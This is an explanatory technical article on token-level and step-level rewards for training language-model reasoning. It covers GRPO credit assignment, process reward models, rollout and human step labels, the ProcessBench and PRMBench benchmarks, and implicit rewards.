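# Token-level and segment-level rewards for chain-of-thought reasoning

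## Why would a model's reasoning need more than one reward per answer?

Token-level and segment-level rewards score parts of a language model's written reasoning during training, down to single words. It is more common to score the whole answer once. Both approaches belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system produces an output, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score highly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) places the breakthrough for reasoning between 2023 and 2025, when researchers found that rewarding only correct final answers could teach large language models to work through long problems.

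A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate work, the chain of thought, before its final answer. In training, the model receives a number called a reward. This is usually an outcome reward, which is 1 for the whole response if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An outcome reward is easy to compute for mathematics, since a program can compare the answer with a key, but it provides very little information about a long text. A single 0 at the end does not help with credit assignment, the problem of deciding which parts of a response caused its success or failure.

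Take a small exercise. Pens cost $2 for 3; what do 12 pens and a $5 notebook cost after a 10% discount? Suppose a model writes:

1. 12 pens make 4 packs.
2. 4 packs cost $8.
3. With the notebook, 8 + 5 = 12.
4. After the discount, the total is $10.80.

The right answer is $11.70. Step 3 contains the only mistake. Steps 1 and 2 are correct, and step 4 performs the right operation on a wrong total. The outcome reward of 0 applies to all four steps.

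### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Applying reinforcement learning to text requires defining states and actions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the usual definitions. The state s_t is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action a_t is the next token. Transitions between states are deterministic because each new state is the old text with the new token added. The policy π is the model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability in each state. The goal of training is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over a response.

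Write r_t for the reward that arrives with token t. An outcome reward makes r_t zero everywhere except at the last token. A step-level reward puts a number at the last token of each step and zeros in between, and a token-level reward can put a number anywhere. Pan and colleagues trace the difficulty of credit assignment to the first pattern, in which a response of any length carries one informative entry. (In the pens response even that entry is 0.)

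### Value and advantage

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected sum of the rewards still to come. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, this is the probability that the policy reaches the correct answer from the text written so far. The value depends on the policy as well as the text, so the same half-finished solution can have a higher value for a stronger model. The direct way to estimate it is to sample many continuations from the model, called rollouts, and calculate the fraction that reach the correct answer.

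The advantage of a token is the reward it brings plus the change in value:

A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This difference measures how much better the token did than the policy's average from the same point. The same subtraction works for a whole step, using the values before and after it. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
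| 1. 4 packs | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2. $8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 3. 8 + 5 = 12 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. $10.80 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The model starts with a 0.5 chance of solving the problem. Two sound steps raise the chance to 0.7, and the addition error lowers it to 0.1. The chance stays above zero because the model could still notice the error and correct it. Step 4 commits to an answer, so the model can no longer correct the error and the chance falls by 0.1 to zero, even though the step's arithmetic is sound.

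The four advantages add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the value at the start (0.5). With an outcome reward, the sum always equals this difference because the intermediate values cancel, so the advantages only divide the difference among the steps.

### The policy-gradient update

How do such numbers change a model? Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable parameters, θ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the main family of methods, policy gradients, to one line:

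change in θ ∝ A_t × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The second factor is the direction that moves the parameters to make token a_t more probable in state s_t. The first factor is a number that scales this update. The token becomes more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a larger magnitude means a larger update. Training sums these updates over all the tokens of a response and averages over many responses. A token-level or segment-level reward affects the model through the first factor.

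The weight on token t's gradient can be the response's total reward or only the reward that arrives after token t. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, can make the update less noisy, and it leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen. Using the true advantage as the weight gives the least noise in theory, provided it can be computed accurately.

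Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that became standard for training chat models, tries to give each token its own advantage by using a second copy of the language model to predict the value at every token. The extra copy takes up memory, and according to the textbook, research has not established how best to train a value network from a language model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way around the second network, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy samples a group of responses, and each response i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage is

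A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token of response i receives this same A_i. The responses serve as each other's baseline. *FIPO* (2026) draws the contrast with PPO: GRPO spreads one number across the entire sequence, whatever any token contributed to the result.

In the pens example, suppose four of the group's eight responses are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right response gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The response above is wrong, so "4 packs", "$8" and "8 + 5 = 12" all get −1. The update lowers the probability of the two correct steps using the same multiplier as for the mistake.

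The multiplier depends on how many responses in the group are right. If only one response in eight is right, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves, so a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. This changes how much each question counts relative to the others, but every token in a response still gets the same credit.

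Even when every token gets the same multiplier, token probabilities change by different amounts because the gradient factor differs from token to token. This factor is close to zero where the model was already almost certain of its choice. The differences reflect the model's confidence, which doesn't indicate whether the step was right.

### Why flat credit works at all, and where it strains

GRPO can train good reasoners with flat credit because the credit each step receives averages out over many responses. In the illustrative values, responses that begin with steps 1 and 2 as written end correctly seven times in ten. With multipliers of +1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones, the tokens of step 2 receive +0.4 on average. Responses that go on to "8 + 5 = 12" succeed one time in ten, so the tokens of that step receive −0.8 on average. Over enough samples, training therefore makes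 step 2 more likely and the incorrect addition less likely.

A single reward per answer needs many samples to credit each step accurately. For example, one failed response gives −1 to a step whose long-run average is +0.4, and only further samples can correct the error. Those samples will rarely contain the same text because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the number of possible states grows exponentially with length. The averaging therefore depends on the model treating similar steps in similar contexts alike.

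Giving every token equal credit becomes a bigger problem as responses get longer, and they have become much longer since GRPO appeared. *DeepSeekMath* limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Zhang puts typical traces at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Zhang calls equal credit "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

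Figures for particular models support that range. On AIME 2025, an American high-school competition, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 13,000 output tokens for GPT-5 at its high setting, 15,000 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 23,000 for DeepSeek's own V3.2-Speciale. On the February 2025 round of HMMT, another competition, the five models in the comparison used between 16,000 and 31,000. Length depends on the model as much as on the problem. On a common set of olympiad problems, *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) found averages of 2,600 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6,700 for GPT-5 and 17,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with a plain prompt.

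GRPO gives a response a single reward, even if it is 23,000 tokens long. For agents, which are models that use tools over many turns, Zhang puts the total at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. If an agent makes a wrong tool call in the third turn and then fails the task, the dozens of sound actions that followed receive the same penalty as the mistake.

### From the whole response to the single token

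The alternative is to divide the response into segments and reward each one. A segment is any stretch of consecutive tokens that receives one reward. A step is a segment meant to hold one complete move in the reasoning, like each of the four lines about the pens. A segment can be as short as a single token or as long as the whole response.

A single reward for the whole response measures exactly what the trainer wants, a correct answer, and the trainer can check it without judging the reasoning in between. But it doesn't show where the reasoning went right or wrong. Rewarding each step requires a way to judge it, often a process reward model (a model that scores steps and makes errors of its own), and someone has to decide where steps begin and end.

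Scoring each step separately also does not guarantee that a step is credited only for its own quality. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. Suppose the normalized scores for the pens response were +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages for steps 1 to 4 would then be 0, −1, −2 and −1. The mistake in step 3 now receives the largest penalty, but step 2 is still penalized despite being correct, because its advantage includes the scores of later steps.

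Token-level rewards score each choice the model makes, and there is good evidence that a single token can determine whether a response succeeds. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate after each token for seven small open models on three sets of mathematics problems, running 64 rollouts from each position and counting correct answers. They call a token a cliff token when it lowers the success rate by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling noise. In one trace, Llama-3.1-8B is factorizing 1,092 and writes a second 7 where a 3 belongs, after which most continuations fail.

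Researchers tested whether cliff tokens trigger failure by resampling wrong traces from just before and just after the first one. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, a single new attempt succeeded 60% of the time when it started before the token and 23% when it started after.

Step 3 of the pens example would look much the same under this kind of measurement. The tokens "8 + 5 =" are correct and nearly all of the −0.6 comes from "12", but a step-level reward penalises the whole line.

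Token-level values can be hard to interpret, though, because a drop marks where the odds of a right answer worsened, and the written error may be somewhere else. In a trace by Qwen3-4B on an AIME problem, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the miscalculation, which produced the number 443. The rate climbed to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Among the 358 traces with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still ended in the right answer.

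Ko and colleagues used 4,047 A100 GPU hours to score tokens with rollouts for 1,610 model-problem pairs, or about two and a half hours per trace. Because every token needs its own rollouts, and each rollout runs to the end of the solution, the work grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. A trace of 20,000 tokens would take about 1,600 times as much sampling as one of 500. That is far too much to repeat throughout a training run, so a practical token-level method has to estimate its rewards with less compute. Whether finer rewards then produce better models has to be tested experimentally.

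Even 64 rollouts per position are only enough to detect large changes. For a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, as at step 1, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.09, so the gain is hard to distinguish from chance. The fall of 0.6 at step 3 is easy to detect. Smaller units mean more differences to measure, most of them close to zero. Steps and longer segments require fewer estimates. The pens response needs five value estimates for its four steps, however many tokens those steps contain.

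## How are reasoning steps judged, and how reliable are the judgements?

A step-level reward needs a number for every step. The pens example used invented numbers, but a real training run has to get them from people, rollouts or another language model. These sources often disagree about the same step, partly because of error and partly because they measure different things.

### What a step score can mean

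A step score can measure correctness, meaning that the step is true or follows from the text before it. It can instead measure value, the policy's chance of success after the step, or advantage, the change in that chance. With the invented values, the pens response gets these scores:

| Step | Correct? | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 packs | Yes | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2. $8 | Yes | 0.7 | +0.1 |
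| 3. 8 + 5 = 12 | No | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. $10.80 | Debatable | 0 | −0.1 |

Step 4 takes 10% off $12, which is valid arithmetic on a wrong premise. It would pass a check of the operation alone but fail a check against the problem. Its value is 0, the lowest in the response, but its advantage is only −0.1. A trainer who rewards value would therefore score step 4 below the addition mistake, while one who rewards advantage would penalize the addition mistake six times as heavily as step 4.

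The measures can also differ on correct steps. A correct opening step on a very hard problem may have a value of 0.05, because the policy usually fails later. A step restating that 4 packs hold 12 pens is correct, but its advantage is close to zero.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, says that a process reward model (PRM) should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model should predict future success. Many PRMs blur the two because their training labels estimate future success.

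### Labels from people

The best-known human labels come from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and people marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

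A positive label thus requires progress as well as correctness. The PRM learns to predict the label at the end of each step. The researchers got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive, so that the score reflects correctness without requiring progress. They then multiplied the step scores to get the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct.

Labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions before they could start. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one way of solving the problem.

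The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly for labelling, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller trial, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM by best-of-n, in which a reward model picks one of n sampled solutions. On 234 recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 samples each, the PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models had different training data, so step labels may not explain the whole gap between them, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where the models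 were trained on identical solutions.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labelling is slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the labellers with sampling. As *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the method, a language model called the completer writes N rollouts from the end of step t. The estimated value is

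V̂(s_t) = (number of completions that reach the correct answer) / N

A trainer can use this fraction directly, as a soft label, or turn it into a yes or no, as a hard label. The usual hard label counts a step as correct if even one completion succeeds. Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, and their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. (The same rollouts can supply rewards during training without any PRM.)

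The standard error of the estimate is √(V(1 − V)/N). The table shows the standard error for 8 and 32 rollouts, and the mistakes that the one-success rule makes in two cases.

| | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error when the value is 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Standard error of a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Chance of passing a wrong step with value 0.1 | 57% | 97% |
| Chance of failing a correct step with value 0.05 | 66% | 19% |

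With 32 rollouts at each end, the gain of 0.1 for step 2 of the pens response is still smaller than its standard error. The gain would reach two standard errors with about 180 rollouts at each end.

Sampling more rollouts does not fix the hard labels either, because a step counts as correct if at least one rollout succeeds. Step 3 contains the mistake, but the model still recovers from it one time in ten. The chance that step 3 is labelled correct is 57% with 8 rollouts and 97% with 32, so extra rollouts make the label less reliable even though they improve the estimate of the step's value. When step 3 is labelled correct, step 4, which has a value of 0, looks like the first error.

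Lucky guesses can also make a wrong step look correct. On a yes-or-no question, a model that has written nonsense may still guess right half the time, and at least one of 8 rollouts will then succeed 99.6% of the time. A correct step can look wrong when the problem is too hard for the completer. If the completer reaches the right answer from that step only 5% of the time, all 8 rollouts will fail about two times in three.

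The labels therefore depend on the completer as well as the step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProcessBench* that the labels would fail to show whether steps written by a different model are correct.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute on long solutions, even when they start only at the ends of steps. If completions are about as long as the text they replace, labelling a 700-token solution of ten steps with 8 rollouts per step takes 80 completions and about 28,000 tokens. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that typically wrote more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each, when split at blank lines. Labelling a single 4,500-token solution with 150 such steps would take 1,200 completions and 2.7 million tokens at 8 rollouts per step, or 10.8 million tokens at 32.

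In their own experiments, Xiong and colleagues used much shorter solutions of about seven steps each, with 16 rollouts per step. Labelling solutions to 40,000 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model still took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes *OmegaPRM*, which saves compute by using binary search to find the first error in a wrong solution. The method runs rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, it searches the second half for the error, and otherwise the first half. Repeating this finds the first error among 150 steps after testing about 8 positions. But the search relies on rollouts failing once an error has occurred, so it can move to the wrong half if the model recovers from an error.

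### What happens after the first error

Step 4 of the pens response is hard to label because it builds on an earlier mistake, and researchers deal with such steps in several ways. For most of PRM800K, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first one whose rollouts all failed. *AutoPRM* (2024) asked annotators to find the first significant error and marked the steps after it as incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole text up to each step, so a text that contains a logical error stays wrong however it continues.

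These conventions make sense for a solution that never revisits earlier steps, but reasoning models often do revisit them. Suppose that after step 3 the model writes "Wait, 8 + 5 is 13" and reaches $11.70. The correction is right, and it might raise the value from 0.1 to 0.9. If every step after the first error counts as wrong, the correction gets the same label as the mistake, and training on that label would discourage the policy from correcting itself.

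When a model corrects an earlier error in its solution, a label for the whole text doesn't credit the correction, because the text still contains the error. Stopping the labelling at the first error avoids a false label, but leaves the process reward model (PRM) with no examples of good corrections. If the correction raised the estimated chance of reaching the right answer by 0.8, an advantage estimate would reward it with +0.8, and nobody would have to decide whether the solution as a whole is now correct.

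Recoveries like this are common, as the cliff-token traces of Ko and colleagues showed.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026), a human-labelled test of agents that use tools, has a neutral label for exploratory actions that contribute nothing. The language models tested as judges had trouble telling these actions from errors, and they leaned strongly towards positive labels.

### Labels from language models and formal checkers

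A language model can also judge a step by reading it. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check each step of 860,000 solutions. This measures correctness more directly than rollouts do and does not require the policy to finish the solution, but the judge must be able to follow the mathematics.

How well models agree depends on what they have to judge. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the model QwQ-32B to label steps in tasks where a model searches for documents and then answers a question. The research team labelled 50 trajectories and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. The paper also reports an audit by a frontier model. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning.

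Those reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and each was judged on whether it gave "new useful information". That is a vaguer question than whether a calculation is right, but a reward for useful reasoning would have to rely on this kind of judgement.

Formal systems offer a stricter check where they apply. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to train a verifier that reads ordinary language. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates labelled reasoning from planning problems written in a formal language. In both cases, the PRM has to apply what it learned from exact, formally derived labels to ordinary written solutions.

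### How ProcessBench and PRMBench test the judges

Best-of-n can show whether a PRM picks solutions with right answers, but not whether it found the mistake in a wrong solution. Two benchmarks test the second ability directly, and *GPRM* (2026) still uses both.

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions with human labels. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote them for problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH, and two harder competition sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A judge must point to the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct.

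Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions, because many hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem. Three annotators read each solution, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept and labelled wrong, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 95.9% of correct GSM8K solutions. The labels are therefore less certain on hard problems, and the benchmark excludes the solutions that annotators disagreed on most.

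The score, which Zheng and colleagues call F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × a_wrong × a_correct / (a_wrong + a_correct)

Here a_wrong is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge finds the first error, and a_correct is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The formula gives a low score to a judge that approves everything. One PRM passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones, so its F1 was 7.7 out of 100.

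*PRMBench* requires a judgement on every step and includes more kinds of error. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) made most of its 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels by having GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions from PRM800K. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found more than 92% of the changes correct.

PRMBench's nine error categories include false statements, contradictions, missing conditions and circular reasoning. Redundancy is also a category, so a true step can count as an error. Scores combine performance on good and bad steps, and random guessing scores 50. In early 2025, people scored 83.8 and the best models scored 68.8.

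Many of the models accepted too many bad steps. ReasonEval-7B correctly judged 95.5% of good steps but only 21.2% of bad ones. Redundancy was especially difficult for PRMs to detect. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the strongest, averaged 73.9 on the categories that test accuracy but scored 50.4 on redundancy, which is about the level of guessing. Its training may be part of the reason, since learning to judge correctness doesn't teach a PRM to mark down a true but unnecessary step.

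### Which labels produce the best PRMs?

Zhang and colleagues compared labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and testing them in two ways. One was a best-of-8 test, in which each PRM chose one of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks. The score is the share of chosen solutions with the right answer.

| Labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
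|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even though the human-labelled dataset was the smallest. They covered only MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on them also scored highest on the two harder sets. Rollouts and the language-model judge labelled the same solutions, so their labels can be compared more directly, and the judge's scored 6.4 points higher.

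The PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts also flagged errors in nearly half of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, as one would expect if rollouts had often failed after correct steps on hard problems. The PRM trained on the judge's labels wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of them.

Best-of-8 gives nearly the opposite ranking, with Qwen's rollout labels first. The differences there are small, and all four PRMs scored below majority voting's 66.2%.

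The two tests can disagree because a right answer may follow from wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues' annotators found errors in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A PRM is right to mark down such a solution, but doing so may lower the PRM's best-of-n score.

PRMs trained on rollouts rarely penalise solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. In 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, a Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 1.2%, while the same model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%. In four other public PRMs, the final step, which usually holds the answer, received the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such PRMs have largely come to assess the final answer.

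How to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but can penalize a perfect solution if the scores are values. Suppose the pens response had been right throughout, with values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.85 and 1. The product is 0.36, even though the last value means the answer is certain to be correct. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, using only the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or model judgements.

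Song and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (−0.05) between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 results across seven PRMs. The best-of-8 averages differed by less than three points, though, so there was little variation to explain. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting step-level scores alongside answer accuracy because the two measure different properties. It also warns against evaluating a policy with the same family of judges that supplied its rewards.

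The Qwen team kept a solution only if rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels clearly beat soft ones after filtering. Before filtering, the two had performed similarly, perhaps because of noise in the labels.

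When asked to find the first error, the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released after filtering a larger dataset scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. o1-mini, a general model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, scored 87.9. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since.

Specialized PRMs have improved more slowly since these results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) proposes a new way to train a PRM and reports a 9.2% improvement on ProcessBench over ordinary supervised training. However, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, released in January 2025, was still the strongest overall in the paper's comparison. The paper attributes this to Qwen's much larger set of step labels.

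### Judges that reason before they score

A standard PRM scores a step immediately, while a generative judge first writes out its reasoning about the step. StepWiser, a generative judge that Xiong and colleagues built, receives the problem, the earlier steps and one new step. It writes an analysis and ends with the word "Positive" or "Negative".

StepWiser is a judge trained with reinforcement learning. For each reasoning step, it writes four analyses, and each analysis gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label from rollouts. GRPO then compares the four rewards. Each analysis is itself a chain of thought that gets only one outcome reward, although StepWiser's purpose is to provide step-level rewards for another model.

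Xiong and colleagues compared ways of labelling steps. One rule passes a step if any of 16 rollouts succeeds. Another divides the value after the step by the value before it and passes the step if the ratio is above a threshold. For step 3 of the pens response, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or 0.14, so the step would fail at a threshold of 0.8, but it would pass the one-success rule 81% of the time.

A third rule, adapted from work by Setlur and colleagues, adds a multiple of an advantage to the value. The advantage is calculated for a stronger policy that makes n attempts and keeps the best, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − V)^n. With four attempts and a multiplier of 1, step 3 would score about −0.55 and fail.

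With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the ProcessBench score was 53.8 under the one-success rule, 60.5 under the ratio rule and 61.9 under the combined rule. Labels that include the change in value therefore helped to locate errors. With 1.5 billion parameters, the three scores were within 1.4 points of each other, so this benefit may depend on a capable judge. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) gives some independent support, reporting a ProcessBench average of 27.7 for a PRM trained on plain rollout values and 36.6 for one trained on labels that reward progress.

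The training method affected the score more than the labelling rule did. With ratio labels, an ordinary PRM scored 35.7. Reinforcement learning without a written analysis raised this to 47.9, and adding the analysis raised it to 60.5. For the smaller model, the analysis added only about two points, probably because that model's reasoning was too weak to help much.

StepWiser also depended on balanced training data. When 56.5% of the training examples were positive instead of 50%, the full 7-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9, and it approved too many steps. The same bias towards positive labels appeared in PRMBench and AgentProcessBench.

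Having a judge write eight analyses and taking a majority vote raised the best score from 61.9 to 64.1, still below the 73.5 of the Qwen PRM of the same size, which uses no written analysis. The comparison is uneven because the Qwen PRM was built on a model specialized in mathematics, and its labels were filtered with a 72-billion-parameter judge. But it suggests that better labels can matter as much as a better form of judge.

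Large gains on ProcessBench can also bring much smaller gains in solving problems. StepWiser beat an ordinary PRM trained on ratio labels by nearly 25 points at finding errors, but by only 2.3 points when each judge guided a policy on 500 MATH problems. Xiong and colleagues had each judge check solutions as the policy wrote them, and the policy retried a rejected step up to five times. The policy solved 73.3% of the problems alone, 76.7% with the PRM and 79.0% with StepWiser.

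A judge may not need rollouts or human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM by having a language model assess several solutions together. On ProcessBench's four problem sets, the PRM scored 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than the same base model judging each solution separately. Its highest score was only 58.3, so the method can improve a weak judge but is not yet a substitute for good labels.

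### Long traces and changing policies

The solutions in these benchmarks are short by current standards. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, depending on the problem set and whether they contain an error, and those in PRMBench average 13.4. Xiong and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test StepWiser on reasoning models that produce more than 150 steps.

Finding the first error gets harder as solutions get longer, even if the judge is equally accurate at every step. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, independently. It would pass a correct seven-step solution 93% of the time, but a correct 150-step solution only 22% of the time. In practice the errors won't be independent, and a long trace also contains false starts and corrections, which the first-error rule handles badly. A high ProcessBench score is therefore weak evidence that a judge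 can supply reliable rewards throughout a long chain of thought.

Pan and colleagues point out that during training, the policy gradually moves towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even a small rewording creates a new state and can change the score substantially. The benchmarks use a fixed set of solutions, so they can't show how a judge's errors change as a policy learns from the judge's scores.

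## How can reward be assigned to single tokens?

Ko and colleagues needed about two and a half GPU hours to score the tokens of one trace with rollouts. Methods that use less compute score each token from numbers that language models already compute, namely the probabilities a model gives to tokens and the gradients that show how a small change to a token would change a model's output. Most need only a few extra passes through a model for each response. However, the score may reflect how surprising, typical or noticeable a token is rather than how it affects the answer.

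### Why "so" is neither right nor wrong

Unlike a reasoning step, most single tokens make no claim, so words like "the" and "so" can't be right or wrong on their own. Even digits can be ambiguous. If a model writes "8 + 5 = 12" one digit at a time, the "1" is also the correct first digit of 13.

Even for whole steps, correctness can be a poor guide to usefulness. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that an incorrect step can help a model reach the answer by ruling out an approach.

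A token can still have an advantage. Suppose the pens response has just reached "8 + 5 = 12", where the value is 0.1. The policy usually continues with "So", which lowers the value to 0.05 and so has an advantage of −0.05. Occasionally it continues with "Wait", which raises the value to 0.6 and has an advantage of +0.5. After a correct "8 + 5 = 13", "So" might have an advantage of zero. A token's advantage depends on the text before it and on what else the policy might have written.

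We can therefore directly test any token signal that takes little compute by running rollouts before and after a sample of tokens and checking whether the signal agrees with the change in success rate. Most of the results below are accuracies after training, which show whether a signal helped but not whether it identified the right tokens.

### Implicit rewards

An implicit reward compares two language models. One is a frozen reference model, π_ref. The other, π_φ, starts as a copy of it and learns to serve as a reward model. The score of a whole response y is

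r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a constant that sets the scale. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

r(y) = Σ_t r_t, with r_t = β log [π_φ(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

Each token reward r_t is positive if the reward model assigns the token a higher probability than the reference model does. A token that is equally unlikely under both models gets zero, so the comparison removes some of the effect of low probability on the reward.

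Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that outcome labels are enough to train such a model, without step labels. They apply the sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), to r(y) and treat the result as the predicted probability that the response is correct. They then train π_φ so that this probability matches the label, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

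How can a label for the whole response teach the model about single tokens? Differentiating the training loss gives an update proportional to

(label − σ(r(y))) × Σ_t ∇ log π_φ(a_t | s_t)

Every token of the response gets the same multiplier, so implicit rewards rely on the same averaging over many responses as GRPO. Unlike GRPO, they store the result in a second model, which can score each token of a new response.

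The running total of the token rewards also has a meaning. Write q_t for the sum up to token t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q_t = β log E[e^(r(y)/β)]

where the average E is over complete responses that the reference model might write from that point. The proof is short. The quantity e^(r(y)/β) is the ratio π_φ(y)/π_ref(y), which splits into a ratio for the text so far and a ratio for the continuation. Averaged over the reference model's continuations, the second ratio is exactly 1, because the probabilities that π_φ gives to all continuations add up to 1. Only the ratio for the text so far remains.

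So q_t resembles a value, and each token reward is the change in q_t, like an advantage. The resemblance is limited because the continuations come from the reference model, while the policy keeps changing, and because the average uses the learned score r(y), which may not match correctness. The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it isn't evidence that the token rewards are accurate.

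The average also gives more weight to continuations with higher scores. With β = 0.05, the setting Yuan and colleagues used, a continuation that scores 0.2 higher than another gets about 55 times the weight. This weighting brings the average closer to the one-success rule for rollout labels.

A small β also makes it hard to assign the blame to one token. For the reward model to predict a 10% chance of correctness, r(y) must be about −2.2, so the log ratios must add up to −44. If the "12" in the pens response accounted for the whole sum, the reward model would have to make it about 10^19 times less likely than the reference model does. Training is more likely to spread the change over many tokens, including some that did not contribute to the error.

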